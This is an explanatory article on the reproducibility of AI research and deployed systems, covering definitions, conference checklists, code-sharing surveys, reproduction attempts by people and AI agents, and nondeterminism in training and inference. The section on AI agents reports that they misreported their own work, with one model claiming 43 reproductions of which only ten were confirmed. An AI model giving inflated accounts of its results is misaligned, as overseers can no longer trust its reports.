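# Reproducibility of AI research results and deployed AI systems

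## What reproducibility means and what Li et al. require

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, reproducibility means that independent people can reach the same conclusion as the original authors by following what those authors documented and shared. For AI systems already in use, it also means that an operator or auditor should be able to trace how a system came to behave as it did and make it behave that way again. Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, count reproducibility among the core requirements of trustworthy AI, partly because AI methods are now used in decisions that can harm people when the methods do not work properly.

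People who ask whether an AI result is reproducible may mean whether the same output comes back, whether the same conclusion follows, or whether the conclusion was right. A result is repeatable if the same system produces the same output again from the same inputs and settings. It is reproducible if the same conclusion follows, even if the output differs. A repeatable and reproducible result can still be wrong, because a team can repeat its own mistake.

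### The basic concepts

Most AI systems today contain a model that developers have trained. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the target, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to reduce the error. The weights determine the model's behavior once training ends, so anyone who has them and the code to run them can use the same model without training it again.

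Chance enters training at several points. The weights usually start at random values, and the program shuffles the examples. A computer draws such choices from a sequence that looks random but follows entirely from one starting number, the seed. Two runs with the same seed go through the same sequence of random choices, while two runs with different seeds may end in models with somewhat different weights and different scores. (A fixed seed does not always suffice, because differences in hardware and software can also alter the arithmetic.)

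A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. A model that answers 841 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 84.1 percent. Researchers try to keep the tasks out of the training data because a model could otherwise score well from memory alone.

Artifacts are the shareable materials someone used to produce a result. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors created for a study or that the study generated. In AI, artifacts include code, data, weights, settings and logs.

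### What Li and colleagues ask for

*Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a guide for people who build AI systems, presents reproducibility as one of eight requirements. It groups reproducibility with the technical requirements (robustness, generalization, explainability and transparency) and treats fairness, privacy and accountability as ethical ones. Li, Qi and their colleagues worked at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, and the Association for Computing Machinery published the survey in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023.

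In section 2.4, Li et al. argue for reproducibility on the grounds that AI research combines mathematical derivations, which a reader can check on paper, with computational experiments, which a reader can check only by running them again. They argue that such checking helps people detect, analyze and reduce a system's risks, and they name two risks, vulnerability to specific inputs and unintended bias. They do not explain how it helps, but an invented example can show it. Suppose a developer reports that a model reads chest scans with 95 percent accuracy. An outsider who can rerun the test can get the individual readings, which the published average does not reveal, sort them by patient age or make of scanner, and perhaps find a group for which the model does badly. The outsider can also alter the scans slightly and look for changes that break the model. Li et al. add that when a new method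 can be reproduced, engineers can put it into practice sooner and other researchers can build on it.

Li and colleagues divide what has to be reproducible into data, methods and experiments. The division comes from *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018), which explains each part. Documenting the method means describing what it should do, why it is needed and how it works, preferably with pseudocode. For the data, outsiders need the version of the dataset, how it was split into training and test sets, and the outputs of the experiment. The experiment covers the code, the hardware, the supporting software and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that configure the method. Li and colleagues extend this last part to the whole life of a product, and their list of artifacts runs from code and documentation to the configuration of the deployed system.

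They also distinguish degrees of reproducibility. At the lowest, someone repeats the experiment with the same implementation and data. At a higher degree, someone uses a different implementation or different data. People learn more about why a method works from the higher degree because, as Gundersen and Kjensmo explain, if a result depends on one particular program or computer, the method the paper advertises did not cause it.

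GPT-3 and BERT, large language models from OpenAI and Google, were hard to reproduce when Li and colleagues wrote. They point out that a team would need the strategy for collecting the data, efficient storage for it, a way to schedule work and pass messages among clusters of computers, the right software and hardware, and a good deal of unwritten know-how. In section 4.1.4, they add that training large models is costly and that outsiders can hardly repeat it. Most people who build on such a model therefore adapt it without auditing how it was produced, and may take over its biases. Publishing the weights solves only part of this problem, since outsiders can then run the model but still cannot confirm what went into it. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim about language models whose code and training data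 companies keep private, saying that independent researchers may find experiments on them almost impossible to reproduce.

Li and colleagues mostly ask industry to keep records. In section 3.6 they propose a continuous workflow for trustworthy AI, built on existing practice for updating and monitoring machine learning products. One of its elements is the "extensive management of artifacts": a company should manage its data, code, models, configuration, product designs and operation manuals so that it can assess risks and others can audit the system. If a bank refuses a loan in March and replaces its model in April, nobody can rerun the decision in May unless the bank kept the March weights and configuration and the applicant's data as the system received them. Elsewhere in the survey, Li and colleagues recommend recording where data came from and each step of its processing, and their appendix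 mentions event recorders for self-driving cars, modeled on aircraft flight recorders. Neither section 2.4 nor section 3.6 contains a rule for how close a rerun must come to the original or how long a company must keep its records.

Li and colleagues do not cover nondeterminism or benchmark leakage in section 2.4, the rest of the survey or its appendix. Nondeterminism means getting different outputs from what the user regards as the same inputs and settings. Benchmark leakage occurs when test questions or answers reach a model before or during the test and inflate its score. Omitting nondeterminism matters for their advice to industry, because a complete archive lets the bank repeat its March decision only if the same artifacts yield the same output.

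### What authors share and what comes back

Gundersen (2020) provides a more exact vocabulary in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*. His definition requires independent investigators to draw the same conclusions by following the original investigators' documentation, which can include text, code and data. He distinguishes four types of reproducibility by what the original investigators share.

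| Type | What the authors share | What outsiders must supply |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | Report only | Code and data |
| R2 Code | Report and code | Data |
| R3 Data | Report and data | Code |
| R4 Experiment | Report, code and data | Only a computer and supporting software |

Readers who follow the references in Li et al. will find the labels numbered in roughly the opposite direction. Li et al. cite the 2018 paper, in which Gundersen and Kjensmo used R1 for a rerun with the same code and data and R3 for one with new code and new data.

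Reproduction becomes easier as authors share more, but a success then proves less. A successful R4 attempt confirms the result for one program on one dataset. In a successful R1 attempt, a team working from the report alone writes new code, gathers new data and reaches the same conclusion, so the conclusion evidently doesn't depend on the original code or data. Full sharing is still better, because a failed R1 attempt is very hard to interpret. The original result may have been a fluke, or the report may have left something out. Gundersen cites a team that tried to reproduce the results of the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero and found several details missing from the first paper. Full sharing also keeps every benefit of R1, because outsiders who have everything can still write their own code, and they can replace one component at a time to see which ones the conclusion depends on.

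The types describe the starting materials. To describe how closely a new result matches the old one, Gundersen separates three things that researchers loosely call "the result". In his example, a 2012 study of image recognition, the outcome was the label that the neural network gave to each test image. The analysis turned those labels into error rates, and the interpretation was that such networks could compete with humans on these benchmarks. An experiment is outcome reproducible if repeating it produces the same labels. It is analysis reproducible if the labels differ but the same analysis leads to the same interpretation, and interpretation reproducible if even the analysis differs but the interpretation is the same. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues used this distinction to sort their own attempts to reproduce experiments into identical, consistent or failed. They counted "consistent",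 which meant different numbers but the same conclusion, as a success.

When a second team runs the same program on the same data and hardware, Gundersen says that someone else has pushed the button. He classes this as repeatability, with "little if any value". That seems too harsh. Gundersen and Kjensmo report the view that such a rerun can at least check for fraud, and a team that plans to change one component first needs to know that the unchanged version still gives the original result. But Gundersen is right that the rerun cannot show much about the method. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues warn that the shared code may not even implement the method in the report, in which case rerunning it will give the same result without testing that method.

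### Reproducibility and replicability

Many authors also use the word replicability, and they disagree on which word means what. The ACM awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that it swapped its definitions of the two words that year to match other fields. "Results Reproduced" now means that a different team obtained the result with the authors' own artifacts, and "Results Replicated" means that a different team obtained it with artifacts it developed independently. Badges from before mid-May 2020 have the opposite meanings, so readers have to check the version number. *Overcoming Barriers to Computational Reproducibility* (2026) defines computational reproducibility as the exact recovery of the final results without the original authors' help, and adds that some disciplines call this replicability. For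 the US National Academies, by contrast, replicability requires a new study with newly collected data.

The confusion extends beyond this pair of words. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch et al., 2024) reviews 101 papers published since 2017 and finds eight different concerns under the name “reproducibility.” The most common, at 19.8 percent of the papers, was how to decide reliably which of two or more models is better. Only 16.8 percent dealt mainly with whether a different team could obtain the results from the original code and data.

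Gundersen uses one word for both reproducibility and replication, and gives the detail through types and degrees. This is safer because readers can learn what happened from "R3, with different scores and the same conclusion" but not from "replicated".

### A worked example

Suppose a paper compares two methods on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Method A scores 84.1 and method B scores 83.0, and the authors conclude that A is better. An independent team uses their code and data to train both models again, and gets 83.6 for A and 82.9 for B. Both scores have changed, so the experiment is not outcome reproducible. But A still scores higher and the conclusion still holds, so the experiment is analysis reproducible, of type R4.

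Whether the rerun supports that conclusion depends largely on how the authors worded it. A's lead shrank from eleven questions to seven, which would have counted against them if they had claimed that A beats B by more than one percentage point.

The ranking would reverse if B gained more than 1.1 points on A, and ordinary variation between training runs could cause that. Suppose that 1.1 is the true average lead, and that each method's score varies independently between runs, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of s points. The lead then has a standard deviation of √2 × s. If s is 0.3, the lead varies by about 0.42 points, and B comes out ahead in roughly one rerun out of 200. If s is 1.0, the lead varies by about 1.41 points, and B wins about one time in five. A reader cannot estimate s from a single pair of scores. Yet Raff and colleagues complain that in much of the literature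 a method is declared better because it has more of the best numbers in a table. They recommend proper statistical tests and describe work that compares whole distributions of scores across varied settings.

A different implementation could also reverse the order. Gundersen cites a study of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The study found that different implementations of the same algorithm produced significantly different results. New test data could also reverse the order if A's advantage came from some peculiarity of the original 1,000 questions.

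A misleading ranking that reproduces every time is more troublesome. Raff and colleagues describe a case from metric learning, a field in which models learn to judge how similar two items are. Papers there had introduced new kinds of layers and training procedures along with the idea they were testing, then compared the combination with older methods that had none of these, which made the gains look misleadingly large. If A had been tested this way, it would beat B every time anyone ran the code, with any seed. The lead might vanish only when somebody trained B with the same improvements. Gundersen makes the general point that reproducing an experiment increases trust in the conclusions drawn from it, but only new and different experiments can strengthen the hypothesis behind it.

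## Conference checklists, shared code and attempts to reproduce papers

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and most large conferences now make authors fill in a checklist about what they documented and shared. Authors share far more code and data than they did a decade ago, but the checklists probably explain little of the increase. Attempts to reproduce the papers have had widely different success rates.

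### How the NeurIPS checklist works

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) first required a checklist in 2019. According to Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates*, Joelle Pineau, a managing director at the company's research laboratory, created it. NeurIPS (2021) introduced a broader Paper Checklist, which reused some of the earlier wording and also covered ethics and harm to society.

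In the 2026 version, authors answer 16 questions with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify each answer in a sentence or two. Five of the questions bear directly on reproducibility. Whether or not they share code, authors state if the paper contains everything needed to reproduce its main results. They also state whether they give open access to code and data, with the exact commands to run, and whether they specify settings such as data splits and hyperparameters. The other two questions cover error bars and computing resources. Authors should name the source of the variation shown by the error bars, such as different starting weights or a different split of the data. They should also disclose whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more computing than the paper reports.

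The organizers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but a "No" answer is generally not grounds for rejection if the authors justify it, for instance by explaining that error bars would take too much computation. NeurIPS is stricter about documentation than about code. It warns that a "No" to the first of the five questions "will not be perceived well", but it forbids rejecting a paper just for withholding code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. Authors who withhold code must still provide some way to check the results, such as a full description of the algorithm or access to a hosted model.

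Any checking of the answers is left to the reviewers, who see the checklist. The organizers also publish it with the accepted paper. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) only invites reviewers to use the checklist as a tool, and tells them that they need not read the supplementary material, where authors usually put code. Reviewers may run the code, but the handbook warns them that the submission system does not vet it for security. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (Goldberg et al., 2024) describes a 2024 experiment in which the conference used a language model to help authors compare their answers with the text of their papers.

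AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, introduced checklists in 2021, and the machine learning conference ICML followed in 2023 with one based on the NeurIPS list. ICLR, another machine learning conference, has instead invited authors to add an optional reproducibility statement since 2022. Gundersen and colleagues found that AAAI, IJCAI, NeurIPS and ICML all ask for code and data in their checklists but do not require them.

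### Whether the checklists changed anything

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined 56,800 papers that these five conferences published between 2014 and 2024. A language model read the text of each paper and recorded whether it contained seven kinds of information: open code, open data, data splits, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and experimental setup. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 percent. (A well-known public dataset counts as open data, so authors could qualify without releasing any data of their own.)

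To find out whether the checklists had contributed, the team fitted trend lines for each kind of information at each conference, before and after it introduced its checklist or, at ICLR, its optional statement. Only 15 of the 35 trends steepened, while about half would be expected to steepen by chance if the checklists had made no difference. If each trend had an even chance of steepening, 15 or more would do so 84 percent of the time. Most of the growth also began before the checklists. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with open code grew by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 4.9 afterwards.

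The test is crude because it gives a tiny change the same weight as a huge one, and because a trend can hardly steepen once most papers comply, as with open data, which had reached 91 percent by 2024. ICML also had only two years of data after its checklist. At NeurIPS, which has required a checklist for longest, five of seven trends steepened, compared with ten of 28 elsewhere. Annual growth in the share of NeurIPS papers that describe their hardware rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. Checklists may well persuade authors to report things that take only a sentence, but there is no sign in these data that they sped up the sharing of code.

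Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64 percent of the 2024 papers are reproducible, up from 28 percent in 2014. They did not rerun any experiments. They took two success rates from Gundersen and colleagues, 86 percent for papers that share code and data and 33 percent for papers with open data only, and weighted them by how common each kind of paper was in 2024:

0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

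The remaining 9 percent of papers used private data and add nothing to the total. (The share of papers with open code and data is also 64 percent, but that is a coincidence.)

In a small study, Gundersen and colleagues set out to reproduce the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight of the 30 because they could not get the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 without contacting the authors. Seven papers came with code and data (type R4) and 15 with data only (type R3). They counted a paper as reproduced if at least one of its experiments gave the same result or supported the same conclusion. They reproduced six of the seven R4 papers and five of the 15 R3 papers.

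The study gives two conflicting tallies for the seven R4 papers. In the text, five succeeded fully, one partly and one failed. In the list of individual papers, one succeeded fully, four partly and two failed, which would lower the rate of full or partial success to five in seven. The text is probably right, because the experiment results in the list also give five, one and one if unfinished experiments are left out. One paper is labelled "failed" in the list although none of its completed experiments failed.

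A full success means only that every experiment the team finished agreed with the original. For one paper, the team finished only one experiment out of ten, and it did not finish all the experiments for any of the seven papers. Of the 15 papers with data only, one was a full success, four were partial successes, five were failures and five gave no result.

The growth in sharing is well established, but the 64 percent estimate for 2024 is a rough guess because the rates behind it come from so few papers. The uncertainty formula that Coakley and colleagues use gives a range of about 49 to 97 percent for the true rate behind six out of seven, and about 15 to 58 percent for five out of 15. The estimate would fall to about 35 percent if both rates were at the bottom of their ranges, and rise to about 78 percent if both were at the top. These limits also assume that famous papers from 2012 to 2016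 are representative of ordinary papers from 2024.

The study may be more useful for showing why attempts failed. Gundersen and colleagues could not reproduce any of the five papers whose online dataset differed from the one described, or any of the four that did not explain how the data had been split. Badly documented code did not prevent reproduction as long as they could read it. They also did not find that describing the computing hardware mattered, although hardware was the item whose reporting increased most clearly after the checklists were introduced.

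### Why counts of shared code disagree

Estimates of how many papers share code range from 20 to 77 percent, mostly because surveys count different things. Coakley and colleagues counted any paper whose text mentions a link to its code, and did not test the link. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, downloaded the repositories and had a language model check them for code that trains or tests the paper's model. They also cite the Paper2Code project, whose developers looked for links only in abstracts. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, had an AI agent search the paper and its supplement for code it could access.

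| What counted as shared code | Papers | Share with code |
|---|---|---|
| Link in the abstract (Paper2Code) | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2024 | 20% |
| Repository that downloads and contains training or test code (Hicsonmez and colleagues) | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2024 | 44–53%, depending on the conference |
| Link anywhere in the text (Coakley and colleagues) | Empirical papers at five conferences, 2024 | 69% |
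| Accessible code, including in the supplement (Salunkhe and colleagues) | 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025 | 77% |

Hicsonmez and colleagues found a likely code link in 5,066 NeurIPS 2025 papers but could not download the repository for 2,067 of them. Some of these links pointed to other people's tools, and most of the rest had stopped working or had never worked. Some of the repositories that did download contained only a short description of the project.

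Hicsonmez and colleagues also report a marked decline in code sharing in 2025, but their own counts do not show a marked decline at the three machine learning conferences. The share of papers with code changed by less than two percentage points at ICLR and NeurIPS and rose slightly at ICML.

### Unchecked answers and proposed remedies

Keita and Homan (2026) object in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution". An author who invented the results can answer "Yes" to every question. They point out that the 2024 language model assistant could not have caught this either, because it could check whether a paper claimed to report error bars but not whether the error bars came from real runs.

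Some evidence suggests that authors fill in checklists carelessly. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, published the checklists of its accepted papers in 2025, and Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analyzed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. Among papers in the main track, 44.9 percent of the justifications for a "No" were empty or no longer than ten words. Length is a poor measure of quality, though, since a short reason such as "we used only public data" can be a good one. In six percent of all checklists, the answer to a general question contradicted the answers to the detailed questions under it, which is stronger evidence of carelessness. Authors answered "Yes" more often on reproducibility than on ethics and harm to society.

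Authors may also have a reason to avoid answering "No". Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions to language processing conferences, which found that papers with more "Yes" answers were accepted more often. This may be because better papers earn more "Yes" answers, but an author who sees the pattern has little reason to trust a promise that answering "No" won't hurt a paper's chances.

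Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that conferences check results themselves. Authors would submit their experiment logs, the model's outputs and the program that scores those outputs. A reviewer would then compare the logs with the paper and recompute the scores. Five experienced reviewers who tried recomputing scores needed about five minutes for a short program and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. At an hour each, checking the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 would have taken 5,290 hours, and the proposal also covers rejected submissions. The check would catch copying errors and faulty scoring programs, but not forged outputs or a model that had trained on the test data.

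Keita and Homan want a record that authors cannot edit. Their tool, K-Veritas, runs alongside an experiment and records the code, printed results and hardware activity. An outside service then signs a digital fingerprint of the record, so any later change can be detected. Authors only add a short prefix to the command they already use to run the experiment, and the service never sees their data. The signed record makes it harder to invent numbers, but authors could still run the experiment many times outside the tool and record only the best run, or tamper with the operating system. A badly designed experiment can also produce a properly signed record. Keita and Homan concede that a single signing service could gain too much power over what counts as a legitimate result. They expect it will be three to eight years before conferences could require such records.

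Many conferences outside machine learning already have volunteers test authors' artifacts and award badges. Keita and Homan note that the testing is optional, usually happens after acceptance, and shows that the code can produce results but not that it produced the ones in the paper. They cite a study of nearly 750 machine learning papers at four computer security conferences, in which 40 percent of papers came with artifacts and 44 percent of those artifacts ran. Introducing committees to evaluate artifacts made no statistically significant difference.

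Gundersen and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, under which authors share code and data by default and conferences may reject a paper if its authors have no good reason for withholding them. Privacy is often a good reason to withhold data but seldom applies to code. The easiest gain would therefore come from the 27 percent of 2024 papers that, by Coakley and colleagues' count, used open data but did not share code.

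### Attempts by people

None of these measures shows whether someone else would reach the same conclusion. To test that, Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018, which invited researchers to pick a published paper and try to reproduce it. University courses built their teaching around the challenge. In 2026 it became an official track at NeurIPS, which opens in Sydney on December 6. The organizers write in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that reproductions needed a better reward because the field prizes novelty and a reproduction offers no new method or record score. They welcome failed reproductions as much as successful ones.

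Under the rules in NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, authors must first get their study accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The track's organizers then check only that the study fits the track. The studies remain journal publications and do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings.

The challenge's results cannot establish what share of the field's papers are reproducible, because volunteers choose which papers to test and cover few of them. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that in 2019 it drew 173 submissions, while NeurIPS accepted 1,427 papers. Edward Raff made the largest attempt by one person, spending several years trying to program the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5 percent. When the original authors helped, his success rate was about 85 percent.

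Raff's rate is almost double the 33 percent that Gundersen and colleagues found for papers without code. Raff mostly worked on statistical methods he knew well, while the other team covered all of AI and stopped after 40 hours. He also used a different standard, counting a paper as reproduced if at least 75 percent of its claims held up. Much of the gap may therefore reflect how well the researchers knew the methods and how long they tried.

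### Attempts by AI agents

AI agents, language models that can run programs and work through long tasks, now make it practical to try to reproduce far more papers. Abubakar Abid's August 2026 post on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, *What we learned by reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, is about the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge. The agents kept logbooks, which a language model judged. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organizers instructed this judge not to trust the agents' own verdicts and rechecked every claim to have shown a paper false.

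Earlier tests of such agents differ mainly in how much the agents receive. In CORE-Bench, agents rerun released code that is known to work, and recent models score close to the maximum. In PaperBench, agents rebuild 20 ICML papers without the authors' code. RECLAIM, which Salunkhe and colleagues published in September 2026, uses 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and gives agents whatever the authors released. For each paper, the team chose one result in advance, usually from the experiment that needs the least computing but still supports the main claim, and set a margin of error and a computing limit. For example, for a paper about adapting image models, the agent had to reach 79.42 percent accuracy on a set of satellite images, within the margin.

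The team sorted the papers into three tiers. In Gundersen's terms, Run and Retrain papers are type R4, and Reimplement papers are type R3.

| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent must do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | Run or evaluate the model | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Retrain | Code and data, but no weights | Train the model first | 9 of 33 (27%) |
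| Reimplement | No code (the data are public) | Write the code from the paper | 5 of 33 (15%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 each tried to reproduce every paper once. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the attempts from their logs and outputs, and its verdicts largely matched those of human graders. It confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 runs. The agents' own reports were unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, ten of which the grader confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 and the grader confirmed 27. The exercise cost $4,835, or $66 per confirmed reproduction.

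The other 327 runs do not show that the papers are wrong, because many agents never carried out a proper test. In 63 runs, the agent wrote the method itself and did not check any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 24 it could not get the software to work. Agents rarely ran out of computing time, since the average failed run used only 29 percent of its budget. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded Claude, GPT and Gemini models from the agents they tested because of their cost, so stronger agents might well have succeeded where these four failed.

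In 76 runs, the agent followed the paper faithfully but still missed the published number by more than the margin. No person repeated the experiments on the same computers, so the team cannot tell whether the agent made a mistake, the paper contains an error, or the results differ because of ordinary variation in seeds and hardware. The paper's conclusion may still hold in these cases, because its method may still outperform the alternatives.

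A successful reproduction can also be misleading, because all four models were released after the papers and may have been trained on the released code. An agent that used a fix memorized in training would still count as having reproduced the result.

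## Why repeated runs give different results

Two teams can run the same code on the same data and get different numbers without either making a mistake. This variation may account for some of the scores that the AI agents missed. It arises both when developers train a model and when people query it.

### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

A fixed seed determines the starting weights, the order of examples, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step so that the model cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) found in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* that runs with all these choices fixed still produce different models. Much of the remaining variation comes from rounding.

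A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1230 gives 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

(1230 + 4) + 4 → 1230

1230 + (4 + 4) → 1240

Real computers keep more digits, but the order of additions can still change the last ones. Developers train models on graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores work at the same time. In some operations, each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, and the finishing order changes from run to run. Pham and colleagues add that software libraries often time several ways of doing an operation and choose the fastest, which may vary between runs. A different GPU model or library version can also change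 the order of additions. Spreading the work over many machines can too, because the machines' adjustments to the weights may arrive in a different order (*MLPerf Training Benchmark*, 2019).

Small differences between training runs grow because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Slightly different weights produce slightly different errors on the next examples, which lead to slightly different adjustments, and after thousands of steps the two runs' weights can be far apart. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that variation from low-level software libraries can matter as much as changing all the starting weights. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), which reviews their work, reports that changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent was enough to produce substantial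 differences in performance.

In a 2020 experiment, Pham and colleagues trained an image-recognition network 16 times with fixed seeds, the same software and the same type of GPU. Accuracy ranged from 77.3 to 80.2 percent overall, and from 38.1 to 90.5 percent on pictures of camels. These were the widest gaps they found with fixed seeds, and a single class has so few test pictures that a few changed answers can shift its score a lot. But a paper they cite reported an improvement of 0.8 points over the same network, which is much smaller than the 2.9-point spread in overall accuracy. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 83.8 percent were unaware or unsure that software and hardware could cause any such variation.

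Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, found a similar pattern in other image models. With fixed seeds, the standard deviation of overall accuracy was at most about 0.3 points, while accuracy on single classes varied far more. When all sources of randomness were active, results also varied more for groups of people with few positive examples in the data, which a stable average can hide.

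Developers can force a fixed order of additions, but this slows training. Zhuang and colleagues measured up to 746 percent extra time, although the slowdown depended heavily on the network and the GPU. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility...*, trained a small network 1,000 times and got 1,000 different sets of weights. A deterministic run took 0.48 seconds, compared with 0.18 seconds for an ordinary one.

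### How much language models vary between trainings

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. All learned from the same collection of English text, and only the seeds for the starting weights and the grouping of the text differed. At any given size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent. Two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were of the largest size, and in both the training error had suddenly jumped.

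The individual answers varied much more than the averages. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5, which corresponds to the same answer about 63 percent of the time on four-option questions where chance agreement is 25 percent. Two models with equal scores may therefore fail on different questions.

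With somewhat larger models, only some results vary much between runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly across eight trainings of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even when only the starting weights changed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights. The gain from the training method under study was also steady, at 1.7 to 1.9 points. On one grammar benchmark, though, the method's effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a team with a single seed could have reported either harm or benefit.

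Larger language models may be less sensitive to the random seed used in training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds grow more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. But all these models are far smaller than frontier models, and the trend may not continue at that scale.

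Adapting an existing model to a new task can give different results from one run to the next. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated adaptations of one model that differed only in their random seed. Their scores varied by about twice the ±3.4-point uncertainty from using a particular set of 1,000 test questions. In earlier comparisons, the researchers had assumed that a second run of the same recipe would give the same score.

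### The same model and the same question

A trained language model often gives different answers to the same question, even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and at temperature 0 the program always picks the token with the highest score.

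Generating text with a trained model typically involves no operation that depends on which GPU core finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) showed that the unpredictable order in which cores finish is therefore usually not why repeated runs differ, though many researchers had blamed it. A GPU that multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

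The variation comes from other people's requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. In a large batch, each core has enough work to compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits long sums among the cores and combines the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the last digits of the scores.

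Rounding usually doesn't change which token the model picks, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) records a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent in one run, while "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent in another. Each later token depends on the text so far, so the two answers diverge from there. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers often matched for hundreds of tokens but hardly matched again after the first difference.

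Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were always the same. The answers first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The lab then changed the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

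The fix made the system slower. On a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the ordinary software. The batch-invariant version took 55 seconds at first, and 42 after the laboratory improved one component. The guarantee also holds only for one type of GPU and one version of the software, and it does not apply if a provider changes the model.

### Hardware, number formats and a cheaper fix

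Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 setups, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They compared BF16, a common 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits, with the 32-bit format FP32, which has about seven. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition with 30 questions, and MATH500 has 500.

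| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives near-ties more chances to occur. The number of questions in a benchmark also affects how much its score varies, since one changed answer moves an AIME score by 3.3 points but a MATH500 score by only 0.2. In BF16, the first model's outputs diverged at some point on more than 90 percent of the MATH500 questions, but its accuracy varied by only about one point.

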